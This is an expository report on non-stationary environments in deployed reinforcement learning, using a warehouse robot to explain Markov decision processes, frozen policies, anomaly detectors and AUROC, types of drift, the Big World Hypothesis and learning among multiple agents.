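# Non-stationary environments in deployed reinforcement learning and its safety monitoring

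## Reinforcement learning and the assumption of an unchanging environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers have used the method to play board games, steer balloons and control fusion experiments. Most of the theory assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it did during training, and most deployed systems rely on that assumption.

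A warehouse robot that carries bins from storage shelves to packing stations illustrates what the assumption leaves out. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, including its position, speed, load, battery charge, and the locations of nearby robots. Its *actions* are commands to the wheel motors. The *reward* might be ten points for each bin delivered, with a small deduction for every second that passes and a large one for a collision. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes, and training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward.

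Suppose the search goes well and the robot starts work. Over the following year its wheel bearings wear, so the same motor command moves it slightly less far each month. A contractor resurfaces the floor over a weekend, and the wheels grip less afterward. The other robots receive new software and start cutting across corners they used to leave clear. The operator decides that refrigerated goods must go first. Any of these changes can make the robot's program wrong for the job, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

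### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) defines it as (S, A, P, R). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and these probabilities are called the environment dynamics. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so it doesn't matter how the robot reached its present position.

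A policy π then has a value in each state, namely the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and that highest value V* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

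V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

No date appears anywhere in that equation. P and R are the same functions at every step, so if braking is the best action in some state today, it is the best action in that state next year. One table from states to actions, worked out once, stays optimal for good. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the formal version: in a discounted problem with fixed dynamics, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never changes over time. (In a task with a set number of steps, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, even though the dynamics stay put.)

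Padakandla lists "stationary P and R", meaning transition probabilities and rewards that don't change over time, as an assumption behind the proofs that learning algorithms converge. The algorithms estimate values from many noisy samples, and the estimates converge to the correct values only if the samples keep coming from the same process. Padakandla notes that when the assumption fails, a policy that stays the same over time may no longer be optimal.

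A robot moving at 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 41 centimetres to stop. If it has learned to brake 50 centimetres from the packing station, it stops 9 centimetres short. Resurfacing the floor lowers the coefficient to 0.3, which increases the stopping distance to 68 centimetres, so the robot slides 18 centimetres past the station. Its sensors recorded the same state (position and speed) before and after the resurfacing, but the best action was different. An engineer could repair the model by adding floor friction to the state, but this kind of repair works only for causes that somebody has thought of and has a sensor for.

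### Training a policy, then freezing it

If an optimal policy exists and never changes, it makes sense to look for it once, stop learning and deploy the result. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix" and traces it through most of the field's famous successes. The paper argues that many deployed agents should instead keep learning.

The best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). By Google DeepMind's own account, it learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. Its policy was fixed when it met the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the match consisted of five games between 9 and 15 March, under rules settled in advance, and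 AlphaGo won four. The rules of Go did not change and the match lasted only a week, but Lee was also part of the environment, and he could learn. He won the fourth game with move 78, to which the program had given a one-in-ten-thousand chance, according to an AlphaGo team member interviewed by the University of Toronto. One commentator remarked that Lee could now read AlphaGo better. The team planned to spend the weeks after the match studying the games for ways to improve the program.

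Fusion researchers used a frozen policy for a task with far more complex physics. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to command the 19 control coils of a tokamak in Switzerland ten thousand times a second. Training generally took one to three days in a simulator. The network then ran on the real machine with no further adjustment, and in the main demonstration it held the plasma's current and shape within the target accuracy for about nine-tenths of a second. Because the simulator could not match the real plasma exactly, the researchers varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and other quantities between simulated runs, but they held those values constant within each run. The network thus learned to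 cope with not knowing the plasma's properties, which is a different skill from following them as they change. It did keep control when the team injected extra heat, which alters the plasma considerably, so the skill carried over to some extent. But runs of under a second were too short to test whether the network could cope with a slowly ageing coil.

Loon, an Alphabet company that supplied internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, came closer to a long deployment. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the company's controller learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. In the air, the system only ran the finished network, minute by minute, within a separate layer of safety checks. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, covering nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept its balloons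 near their station more of the time than the hand-built one did and used less power. The simulator included changing winds, so the policy had trained extensively on them. Engineers delivered improvements as new releases, including *cannelloni7*, which flew over Peru in 2019, and *perciatelli44*, which flew over the Pacific. Loon closed in 2021, and it remains unknown how a single frozen controller would have performed over many years.

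Behdin and colleagues conclude that the landmark systems succeeded because their environments were stationary or easy to simulate, or because their deployments were too brief or confined for much to drift. Gazi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about GT Sophy, a racing program that beat champion players of the video game Gran Turismo with a fixed policy. Its opponents varied from race to race, but the car's physics and the goal stayed the same. These successes are good evidence that a frozen policy can work while conditions hold, but weak evidence that it would work for a robot with a ten-year service life.

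Behdin and colleagues built a small simulation of changing conditions, similar to the worn wheel bearing. An agent must swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust builds up in the joint, so that friction grows roughly with the square of elapsed time. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learning agent on an ordinary pendulum but fell behind on the rusting one, because a policy trained at low friction had never learned to apply the larger forces that a stiff joint needs. The pattern held over 30 repetitions. The simulation is highly simplified, and its designers chose a rate of rusting too fast for any frozen policy to keep up. The learning agent also received a correct reward at every step, which a robot in a real warehouse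 may not.

### What a safety monitor does

A frozen policy gives no warning when its conditions change. For example, the robot keeps braking at 50 centimetres even though it now slides past the packing station. Operators therefore add a safety monitor. Its core is a *detector*, a procedure that gives each observation or stretch of behaviour an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. An *anomaly* here is a condition outside the set defined as normal for the agent, and it need not be dangerous.

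*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, follows the usual procedure. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training conditions.) The fixed policy first runs in its normal environment, and recordings of what happens become the *reference data* to which the detector is fitted. The detector then gives each time step a score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that something is wrong.

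One common kind of score measures the error of a model trained on the reference data to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the model predicts that a motor command will move the robot 10 centimetres and the robot moves 9.4, the score reflects the 6-millimetre difference. PEDM, the detector with the best average result in the benchmark, uses several neural networks that each predict a number of possible next states. Its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest prediction, so an outcome close to any of these predictions scores low.

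The threshold determines how large a score must be to raise an alarm. Most detectors in the benchmark set it at a high percentile of the scores from normal runs. A robot that produces ten scores a second produces 600 a minute, so even with the threshold at the 99th percentile, about six scores will exceed it every minute during normal operation. Each is a *false alarm*, an alarm raised when nothing has changed that the detector was meant to report. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leads to more *missed faults*, real changes whose scores never reach the threshold.

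*Detection delay* is the time between a change and the first alarm after it. A monitor that takes two hours rather than two seconds to report a cracked axle may be useless. If a detector never raises an alarm, the benchmark records the last step of the run as the moment of detection, so a long average delay can mean either slow detection or a number of missed changes.

### Reading an AUROC

False alarms and missed faults both depend on the detector's threshold, which makes detectors hard to compare. Researchers therefore use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalous moments that the detector flags (the true-positive rate) against the share of normal moments that it flags (the false-positive rate) as the threshold moves from very high to very low.

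That area has a simpler meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The proof, which *Probability interpretation of AUC* (2021) sets out, takes a few lines. Let normal scores X₀ have density f₀ and anomalous scores X₁ have density f₁. At threshold t the true-positive rate is P(X₁ > t). Lowering the threshold slightly past t adds f₀(t) dt to the false-positive rate. The area is therefore

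AUROC = ∫ P(X₁ > t) f₀(t) dt = P(X₁ > X₀).

The AUROC is the share of anomalous scores that lie above a threshold, averaged over using each normal score as the threshold. If three normal moments score 1, 2 and 4 and three anomalous ones score 3, 5 and 6, the anomalous moment has the higher score in all of the nine pairs except 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and one that guesses has 0.5.

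The benchmark's test environment is LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. When Mittag and colleagues abruptly rescaled the craft's movements, as a new floor might do to the robot's, the best detector scored 0.927. When they phased in the same change over 200 steps to imitate mechanical wear, the best score was 0.869. When the change took effect only while the main engine was firing, the best score fell to 0.636, not far above guessing.

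A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms for operators to tolerate. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports that the leading detector had an average AUROC of 0.958 across six environments. When its threshold was set to flag 95% of anomalous moments, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. At that rate, a monitor scoring the warehouse robot ten times a second would wrongly flag about 77 normal moments a minute.

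A detector's AUROC also depends on which normal moments researchers use for comparison. Many tests, including those in *DEEDEE* (2025), inject a fault partway through a run and label everything before it normal and everything after it anomalous. But anomaly scores often rise during a healthy run, so a detector can get a good AUROC just by distinguishing later moments from earlier ones. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each moment after the fault with the same moment in a matching run without the fault. Under that comparison, the AUROC of one detector in their earlier benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

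In all these tests, the experimenter injects the fault and normal conditions stay the same throughout, so the detector ought to report every change. In the warehouse, normal conditions can change too. A good detector will rightly raise an alarm about the new floor on Monday morning, but by Thursday the same alarm is a nuisance. The obvious remedy is to let the detector learn the new floor as normal, but if a bearing happens to be failing that week, the detector may learn the failing bearing as normal too. A policy that keeps learning raises a similar difficulty, since it can push the motors harder to make up for the worn bearing and keep deliveries on time until the wheel seizes. When the robot's data change, should the system learn from the change, report it, or do both?

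## What non-stationarity means

*Non-stationarity* is change over time in the dynamics, the reward or other agents' behaviour, as the agent experiences them. For the warehouse robot, examples include a resurfaced floor, a dirty camera lens and a new delivery priority. All three can make the robot perform worse, but they show up differently in its data and need different fixes, so whether it should learn from a change or report it depends partly on the kind of change.

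### Adding time to the model

The simplest way to describe a changing environment is to date its dynamics and its reward. A non-stationary Markov decision process has the same states and actions as the ordinary kind, but it has Pₜ and Rₜ in place of P and R, where t is the time step. The Bellman equation becomes

V*ₜ(s) = maxₐ [ Rₜ(s, a) + γ Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) V*ₜ₊₁(s′) ]

The best action in a given state can now differ from one step to the next, so the optimal policy needs a time index too, as in the definition in *Breaking Feedback-Blindness* (2026). Today's values also depend on tomorrow's dynamics, through V*ₜ₊₁. If the contractor is due on Saturday, the robot may do best to move the fragile stock on Friday, while the floor still has good grip. It can't infer this from data about Friday's floor.

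An agent needs some assumption about how its environment changes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the dynamics can change in any way at any moment, experience carries no consistent signal and learning is impossible. The paper describes two assumptions that researchers often add. One is Lipschitz continuity, under which the dynamics and reward can change by at most a constant C times the elapsed time. The other allows sudden changes but assumes that the environment stays fixed between them.

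These assumptions support different inferences. Suppose the floor's friction coefficient starts at 0.5 and wear lowers it by at most 0.01 a month. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes 50 centimetres from the station stops in time as long as the coefficient stays above about 0.41, so engineers can rely on the policy for nine months without a new measurement. If the coefficient can jump, they have no such guarantee for even an hour. However, all the data since the last jump come from one process, so the robot can average them without including outdated measurements.

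Padakandla represents the version with jumps as a family of Markov decision processes and a series of *change points* T₁, T₂, …, when one process replaces another. The ordinary model is the special case in which T₁ is infinite. At the other extreme, the process changes at every step, so nothing learned at one step is guaranteed to hold at the next.

### Hidden modes and contexts

Most models add more structure through a *context*, a hidden condition such as road surface or wear that determines the current dynamics and reward. The agent must then infer the context from its experience.

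*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) summarises hidden-mode models, in which the context takes one of a few values, each with its own Markov decision process. Suppose the robot knows two modes, old floor and new floor. It slides more than 45 centimetres on 10% of hard stops on the old floor and 80% on the new one. The robot starts out 5% confident that it is on the new floor. If the floor doesn't change between stops, each long slide multiplies the odds of the new floor by eight, so the robot's confidence rises to 30% after one long slide, 77% after two and 96% after three. Three stops are enough because the robot considers only two possibilities. But if the slides are really caused by a failing brake, which is neither of these, the robot will still become 96% confident that it is on the new floor.

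According to Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (2026), the early hidden-mode model of Choi and colleagues assumes a known number of modes. Da Silva and colleagues later proposed a way to detect modes that nobody had listed in advance. This helps with the failing brake only by creating a new mode for it, and somebody still has to decide whether that mode is acceptable.

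*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model in which the hidden context stays fixed. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. A visitor's age doesn't change during a visit, so every click adds evidence about the same context, and earlier evidence remains relevant. In the basic case, the number of possible contexts is small and known.

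A hidden-parameter model replaces the short list with one or more continuous numbers, such as mass or friction. An agent that has learned how the robot moves at friction 0.3 and 0.5 can then estimate how it will move at 0.4, even with no experience at that value. If the number changes in a regular pattern, the agent can also forecast it and prepare for the next condition. Tomashevskiy credits a model by Xie and colleagues with this forecasting step.

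How often the context can change matters in all these models. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes three cases. The context may be drawn once per episode (one run of the task, such as one delivery), it may switch at random from step to step, or its switches may also depend on the agent's state or actions. A robot that drives from an old aisle into a resurfaced one is an example of the third case, because its position determines which floor it is on.

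The *block contextual* model in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (Sodhani, Meier and colleagues, 2021) allows for change in the middle of a task. Each context fixes a reward function, a set of transition probabilities and a set of possible observations, and no signal marks when the context changes. Their example is a warehouse robot whose camera view changes as it moves about and attends to different jobs. They assume that the context changes smoothly and that a neural network encoder can estimate it closely from a fixed number of recent transitions. The policy takes this estimate as an extra input. The network's weights stay frozen, so the robot can adapt to a new floor without further training, and engineers could in principle verify the whole network before deployment. Sodhani and colleagues didn't attempt this because current verification methods handle only very small networks.

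They also show how much an error in the estimate can matter. They call two contexts close if every action gives nearly the same reward and next state in both, and they prove that the optimal values in the two contexts differ by at most the distance between the contexts divided by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times the distance, so a slight misjudgement of the floor can have a large effect on long-run reward.

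The assumption about k transitions is the weak point. A robot that always brakes gently never reaches the limit of its tyres' grip, so its transitions look the same on both floors however many it records. It can detect which floor it is on only when a person steps out and it has to brake hard.

*Before We Adapt* (2026) uses an even broader definition. It treats an agent's lifetime as a possibly endless sequence of contexts, where each context also determines which states, actions and observations exist. This includes cases such as a robot that gets a gripper in its third year.

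### What changes, how, and whether the agent can tell

These models provide little information about which changes are likely or how hard they are to notice. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) distinguishes between what changes, how the change unfolds and how directly the agent can observe it, which researchers often conflate.

Almost any part of the robot's task can change. A worn bearing changes the dynamics, a smeared lens changes the observations, a firmware update that rescales the wheel commands changes the effect of the actions, and a decision to deliver refrigerated goods first changes the reward. A detector that scores errors in predicting the next state should react to the worn bearing, but it will miss the new delivery priority because the bins and wheels move as before. It may also fail to distinguish the smeared lens from the worn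 bearing. If the robot seems to have moved 9.4 centimetres when the model predicted 10, either the wheel slipped or the camera's measurement was wrong.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abrupt change from two slower kinds, both of which this report calls *drift*. In one, old and new conditions alternate, with the new becoming more common. If the contractor resurfaces one aisle a night, for example, the robot moves between old floor and new for weeks. In the other, the condition itself changes gradually, as when a bearing wears out. An average over a month of data describes the bearing fairly well as it was halfway through the month, but for the half-finished floor it describes a surface that exists nowhere in the building.

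Some changes recur. For example, cold weather may thicken the grease in the robot's joints every winter, so last winter's policy is worth keeping. Wear does not reverse, so last year's policy for a newer bearing has no further use unless someone replaces the part. Because old policies can become useful again when conditions return, Run and Ding treat recurring change as mainly a problem of memory. They also warn that old records can do harm, because an agent that relies on summer trajectories in January will choose worse actions than one that has discarded them.

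The agent can observe some changes directly. For example, the warehouse's scheduling software may report the new priority to it. More often, the agent can't observe the change directly. In Sodhani and colleagues' example of a car on a wet street, the agent can see the road but has no reading of the friction coefficient.

Khetarpal and colleagues also distinguish changes by cause. *Passive* change happens whatever the agent does, like snow falling on a road, while *active* change results from the agent's behaviour. Many real cases mix the two. Bearings age in storage, but they age faster under a policy that accelerates hard. A robot that learns to push harder to make up for a worn bearing may also wear it out sooner.

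### Real and virtual drift

Researchers who study data-stream classification distinguish two kinds of drift by whether the change invalidates what a system has learned. "Drift" here includes sudden change. Let X be the input and y the correct label. *Real drift* changes P(y | X), so the same input now has a different correct label. *Virtual drift* changes only P(X), the mix of inputs that arrive. Definitions of virtual drift have varied, and Cossu and colleagues settle on one in which every input seen so far keeps its label.

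For a robot, the state corresponds to the input and the right action to the label. Resurfacing causes real drift, because braking at 50 centimetres used to be correct and is now wrong. Virtual drift occurs if the operator moves the best-selling goods to a narrow aisle at the back. The robot visited that aisle only a few times in training and learned a rough policy for it, which was good enough for rare visits but causes trouble now that the robot goes there all day. Cossu and colleagues call this *zoom-in* drift. They call drift *expansionary* when the inputs come from somewhere entirely new, such as an extension to the building.

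The narrow aisle shows that a policy can start failing even when the physical world hasn't changed. Conversely, if every wheel slips 1% more than it did last year, the dynamics have changed, but the best route to the packing station is probably the same.

Whether drift is real or virtual affects the choice of detector. Cossu and colleagues consider methods that track a system's error rate best suited to real drift, and methods that compare old and new inputs suited to virtual drift. A classifier in their setting receives the correct label soon after each prediction, so it can count its errors. A robot is rarely told what the right action would have been. It can count late deliveries, but that count doesn't show whether the floor, the aisle or the robot caused the delays.

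### Where change comes from after deployment

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of non-stationarity that a deployed agent will encounter: its own actions, which alter the situations it later faces; changes in the environment's dynamics; changes in its goals as its owners' priorities change; and *emergent novelty*, meaning sequences of events that did not occur in training. Changes in dynamics are the easiest to study because an experimenter can produce them by altering one number in a simulator.

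Wear is the standard example of non-stationarity. Behdin and colleagues describe an industrial arm whose joints degrade and whose accuracy drifts even though it repeats the same movement all day. Payload can change much faster, since a robot's mass differs between one bin and the next. Seasons and daily traffic cause changes that repeat on several timescales at once, while a market shift or a new regulation can arrive without any pattern.

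In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested learning agents under gradual change of this kind. They trained simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, to walk or run while the body's mass changed every ten episodes, following a noisy wave. The agents couldn't observe the mass. In a second task, an agent moved through four rooms where a random action sometimes replaced the one it intended, with a probability that followed a similar wave. Methods that protect what a network has already learned beat methods that reset part of the network to keep it adaptable. Resetting looks better when tasks switch abruptly, as they did in many earlier studies.

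The size of the change also mattered. Chua and colleagues compared mass changes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the largest the simulator could tolerate. Protecting old knowledge brought little benefit at 25%, where the environment was nearly stationary. Each result averages only five runs. The mass also stayed within a fixed range and could return to earlier values, which favours an agent that remembers. A bearing that only gets worse would be a harder test of the same methods.

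Behdin and colleagues also count the gap between simulator and reality as a source of change. Engineers can't measure friction, mass and inertia exactly, camera images differ from rendered ones, and real motors respond after a delay that the simulator may model incorrectly. The usual remedy is to vary these quantities between simulated runs, as the tokamak team did. Behdin and colleagues report that better methods have cut the real-world data needed to learn grasping from 580,000 samples to 5,000, but they argue that no amount of training data removes the need to keep learning.

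Their argument conflates simulator error with wear. If a simulator has the friction wrong by a constant amount, the robot meets a single change point on the day it starts work, and a few hours of calibration could correct the error permanently. Only wear calls for continual learning, because it starts that day and continues, so a calibration that was right in March is out of date by September.

### The Rusting Pendulum

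Behdin and colleagues' experiment with a rusting hinge, which they call the Rusting Pendulum, isolates the second problem. Its frozen policies fell behind the learning agent, and the equations show how such a fault can stay hidden. At each step the rod's angular speed ω changes according to

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + [ (3g/2l) yₜ + (3/ml²) Aₜ − bₜ ωₜ ] Δt

Here g is gravity, l and m are the rod's length and mass, yₜ is the sine of its angle from upright, Aₜ is the torque the agent applies and Δt is the length of a step. Rust changes only the damping coefficient bₜ, whose growth includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The agent observes the rod's position and speed but never bₜ. This is a passive, one-way drift in the dynamics with a hidden context.

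The learning agent chose among seven torques and used Sarsa(λ), a standard method that updates its value estimates after every step. Its learning rate was fixed at 0.1, so new experience always counted as much as it did at the start, and the agent never stopped adjusting its estimates. There were no resets, so if the rod fell, the agent had to swing it back up from wherever it was.

The damping term multiplies bₜ by the speed. A rod balanced upright hardly moves, so rust has almost no effect on it, and a frozen policy can keep it upright even in a badly rusted joint. Rust becomes a problem only when the rod falls. A detector that predicts the next speed from rust-free reference data also misses the rust while the rod is balanced, because its error from rust is bₜ ωₜ Δt, which stays close to zero. An operator could therefore watch the detector's error for hours without learning anything about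 the joint's condition.

The rust is also hard to detect from the reward, at least for the agent that keeps learning. The penalty at each step is θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A², where θ is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity and A is the torque. A lean of half a radian adds 0.25 to the penalty, but a torque of 2 units adds only 0.004. The agent can therefore push much harder against the rust with almost no added penalty, and its performance stayed close to the best possible while the joint deteriorated.

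The experiment has limits as evidence that frozen policies fail, besides its fast rusting. Behdin and colleagues concede that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. They also plotted each of the 30 runs separately, because confidence intervals poorly represented the different ways the agents failed. The rust in the experiment also depends only on elapsed time. In a real hinge, it would depend partly on how the agent moved, and pushing harder might make it worse.

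### A fact about the world, or about the agent's view?

Adding bₜ and the time to the Rusting Pendulum's state makes the environment stationary, which raises a difficulty for the whole concept of non-stationarity. The same position, speed, rust and time always give the same probabilities for what happens next. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that this works for any Markov decision process whose dynamics or rewards change. If the state is enlarged to ŝ = (s, t), the probabilities p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a) never change. The agent observes only s, so it faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process, one in which part of the state is hidden. Conversely, any partially observable process looks non-stationary to an agent that treats its observations as the full state. Tomashevskiy remarks that non-stationarity may then belong to the agent's understanding and not to the environment.

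Adding time to the state is a valid way to convert a non-stationary environment into a stationary one, but it helps very little. If the state includes the date and time, a robot never visits the same state twice, so it can never collect a second sample of what an action does there. The bigger model helps only if somebody finds a hidden variable that recurs or changes predictably, such as temperature or hours of use.

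Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, give a definition that makes the role of the agent explicit. Let Xₜ be the observation at time t and Uₜ everything the agent has in memory. The environment is non-stationary *with respect to that agent* if

lim sup I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃, … | Uₜ) > 0 as t → ∞

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that however long the agent has been running, its next observation will still contain information about the future that its memory doesn't.

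By Kumar and colleagues' definition, the same environment can be stationary for one agent and non-stationary for another. Suppose a warehouse floor has 10,000 patches, each with its own grip that never changes. The warehouse is stationary for a robot that can remember every patch, because the robot will eventually have nothing left to learn. A robot with room for only 100 patches must overwrite old readings as it moves, so it will be relearning the floor for as long as it works, and the warehouse is non-stationary for it.

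Other environments are non-stationary for every agent. Kumar and colleagues' example is a common test in which a program must recognise handwritten digits while the experimenter scrambles the pixels in a new way every so often. No memory of past scrambles reveals the next one. (The rule that generates the scrambles may itself stay fixed throughout, so the definition detects a supply of news that never runs out, whether or not any law has changed.)

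The wear on the bearing is a real change in the world, and an engineer could measure it with a microscope. Whether it counts as a change in the rules or as movement between states depends on what the robot can sense and remember, which designers partly control when they choose its sensors and memory.

### The Big World Hypothesis

Javed and Sutton argued in 2024 that agents normally have too little memory for their environments. Their *Big World Hypothesis* holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture. According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed, published by the Canadian institute Amii (2023), such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. It has to use an approximation that suits its current surroundings and revise it when it moves to new ones. Javed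 concluded that the promising algorithms for such problems are those that learn continually and need little computation.

Some evidence suggests that continuing to adapt can help even when the environment doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Koop and Silver, in which an agent that kept adjusting to its recent experience outperformed one that converged to a fixed answer. The environment was stationary, but its full state wasn't visible to the agent.

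Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, try to give the hypothesis a firmer basis. Earlier versions imposed a limit on the agent's memory. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as a small program running inside the environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Because the agent is built out of part of the world, it always has less capacity than the world, however large the agent grows, and they prove that it faces a partially observable process. They also show that, under an objective of their own, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. That objective rewards behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from experience, so it favours continual learning almost by construction. It also differs from the objective of, for example, a warehouse operator,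 who wants bins delivered.

The hypothesis isn't true of every task. Behdin and colleagues mention a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game. Kumar and colleagues note that an environment can be non-stationary for an agent even if the agent's best policy eventually stops changing. If old and new information are equally useful, an agent with a full memory gains nothing by replacing old with new. The hypothesis also has commercial backing. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

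The hypothesis matters for safety monitoring even if the agent does not learn after deployment. A detector is also a small program, and its reference data cover only a small part of what the robot will meet. If the world is big in Javed and Sutton's sense, the robot will keep meeting unfamiliar situations throughout its working life, even when nothing is broken. A detector that raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar will therefore keep raising false alarms, and collecting more reference data will only make them less frequent.

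The detector's reference data also determines which changes it can report. If the data covers one summer month, the detector will flag the first cold morning as a fault. Three years of data would include winter, but if the bearings were wearing throughout that period, the detector will also treat worn bearings as normal. Adding a thermometer would let it separate the effects of cold from those of wear. No comparable instrument can measure what the other robots in the aisle are going to do, and their behaviour may also be changing as they learn.

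## When other agents change their behaviour

A warehouse robot's environment can change overnight when the other robots in its aisle learn new behaviour, even if the floor, its wheels and its reward stay the same.

### Markov games

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines it much like a Markov decision process, except that each agent has its own actions and reward, and the transition probabilities depend on all the agents' actions. In the notation used here, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state s and those actions.

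Agent i controls only its own action. The dynamics it experiences at time t are therefore an average over what the others are likely to do:

Pᵢₜ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢₜ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), with the sum running over all a₋ᵢ.

The physical dynamics P on the right have no time index, but the other agents' joint policy π₋ᵢₜ does. When another agent updates its policy, the average on the left can change, and agent i's expected reward can change for the same reason. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process and single-agent methods work. But when they learn, agent i's *best response*, the policy that earns the most given what they do, moves with each of their updates, which researchers call the moving-target problem.

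### Two robots at a crossing

Suppose robots A and B reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 2 points and the other earns nothing. If both wait, each loses 1 point for the delay. If both go, they jam in the middle and have to back out, which costs each of them 10 points. When B goes with probability q, A can expect:

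- from going, 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q
- from waiting, −(1 − q) = q − 1

When B goes only 10% of the time, A gains an average of 0.8 points by going and loses 0.9 by waiting, so A should go. Then a software update makes B go 90% of the time. A now loses an average of 8.8 points by going and 0.1 by waiting, so it should wait, although nothing physical has changed. The two actions break even when B goes 3/13 of the time, or about 23%.

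The problem is worse if both robots learn. Suppose each one retrains every night on the day's log and switches to the best response to what the other did. If both waited on Monday, both will go on Tuesday. After a day of jams, both will wait on Wednesday, and so on. The cycle would end if A always went and B always waited, because neither could then gain by changing alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. The reverse is also an equilibrium, and the robots' rewards give no reason for both to settle on the same one.

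B's learning also depends on A's behaviour. If A always waits, B will learn that going is always rewarded, so a cautious policy can train neighbouring agents to go without waiting. Mechanical changes, such as a worn bearing, don't adapt to the robot's policy in this way.

The robot's memory determines whether a responsive neighbour is non-stationary from its point of view, as it did with the patchwork floor. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A robot that remembered its own move in the last encounter could predict this neighbour perfectly.

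### Five ways of coping

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with changing opponents. ("Opponent" here means any other agent, friendly or not.)

The simplest algorithms ignore the change. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, counts how often the opponent has taken each action and responds to the overall frequencies. If A has seen B go in 100 of 1,000 crossings before B's update, B's overall frequency of going takes about 195 more crossings to pass 23%. A keeps going until then and jams about 175 times.

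Other algorithms *forget* old observations. If A counts only the last 50 crossings, it should switch after about nine, but its estimate of B's behaviour will be noisier than one based on 1,000 crossings. Some of these algorithms have a proof that they converge, but the proof may hold only when the opponent runs the same algorithm.

A third group *responds to a target opponent* chosen by the designer. Minimax-Q, for example, is designed for an opponent that tries to minimise the agent's reward. At the crossing, A would wait twelve times out of thirteen, which limits its average loss to 0.77 points whatever B does. But A would also lose 0.77 points on average against a courteous B, when it could have earned 0.8. Other methods in the group use a list of possible strategies and have the same weakness as the hidden-mode models.

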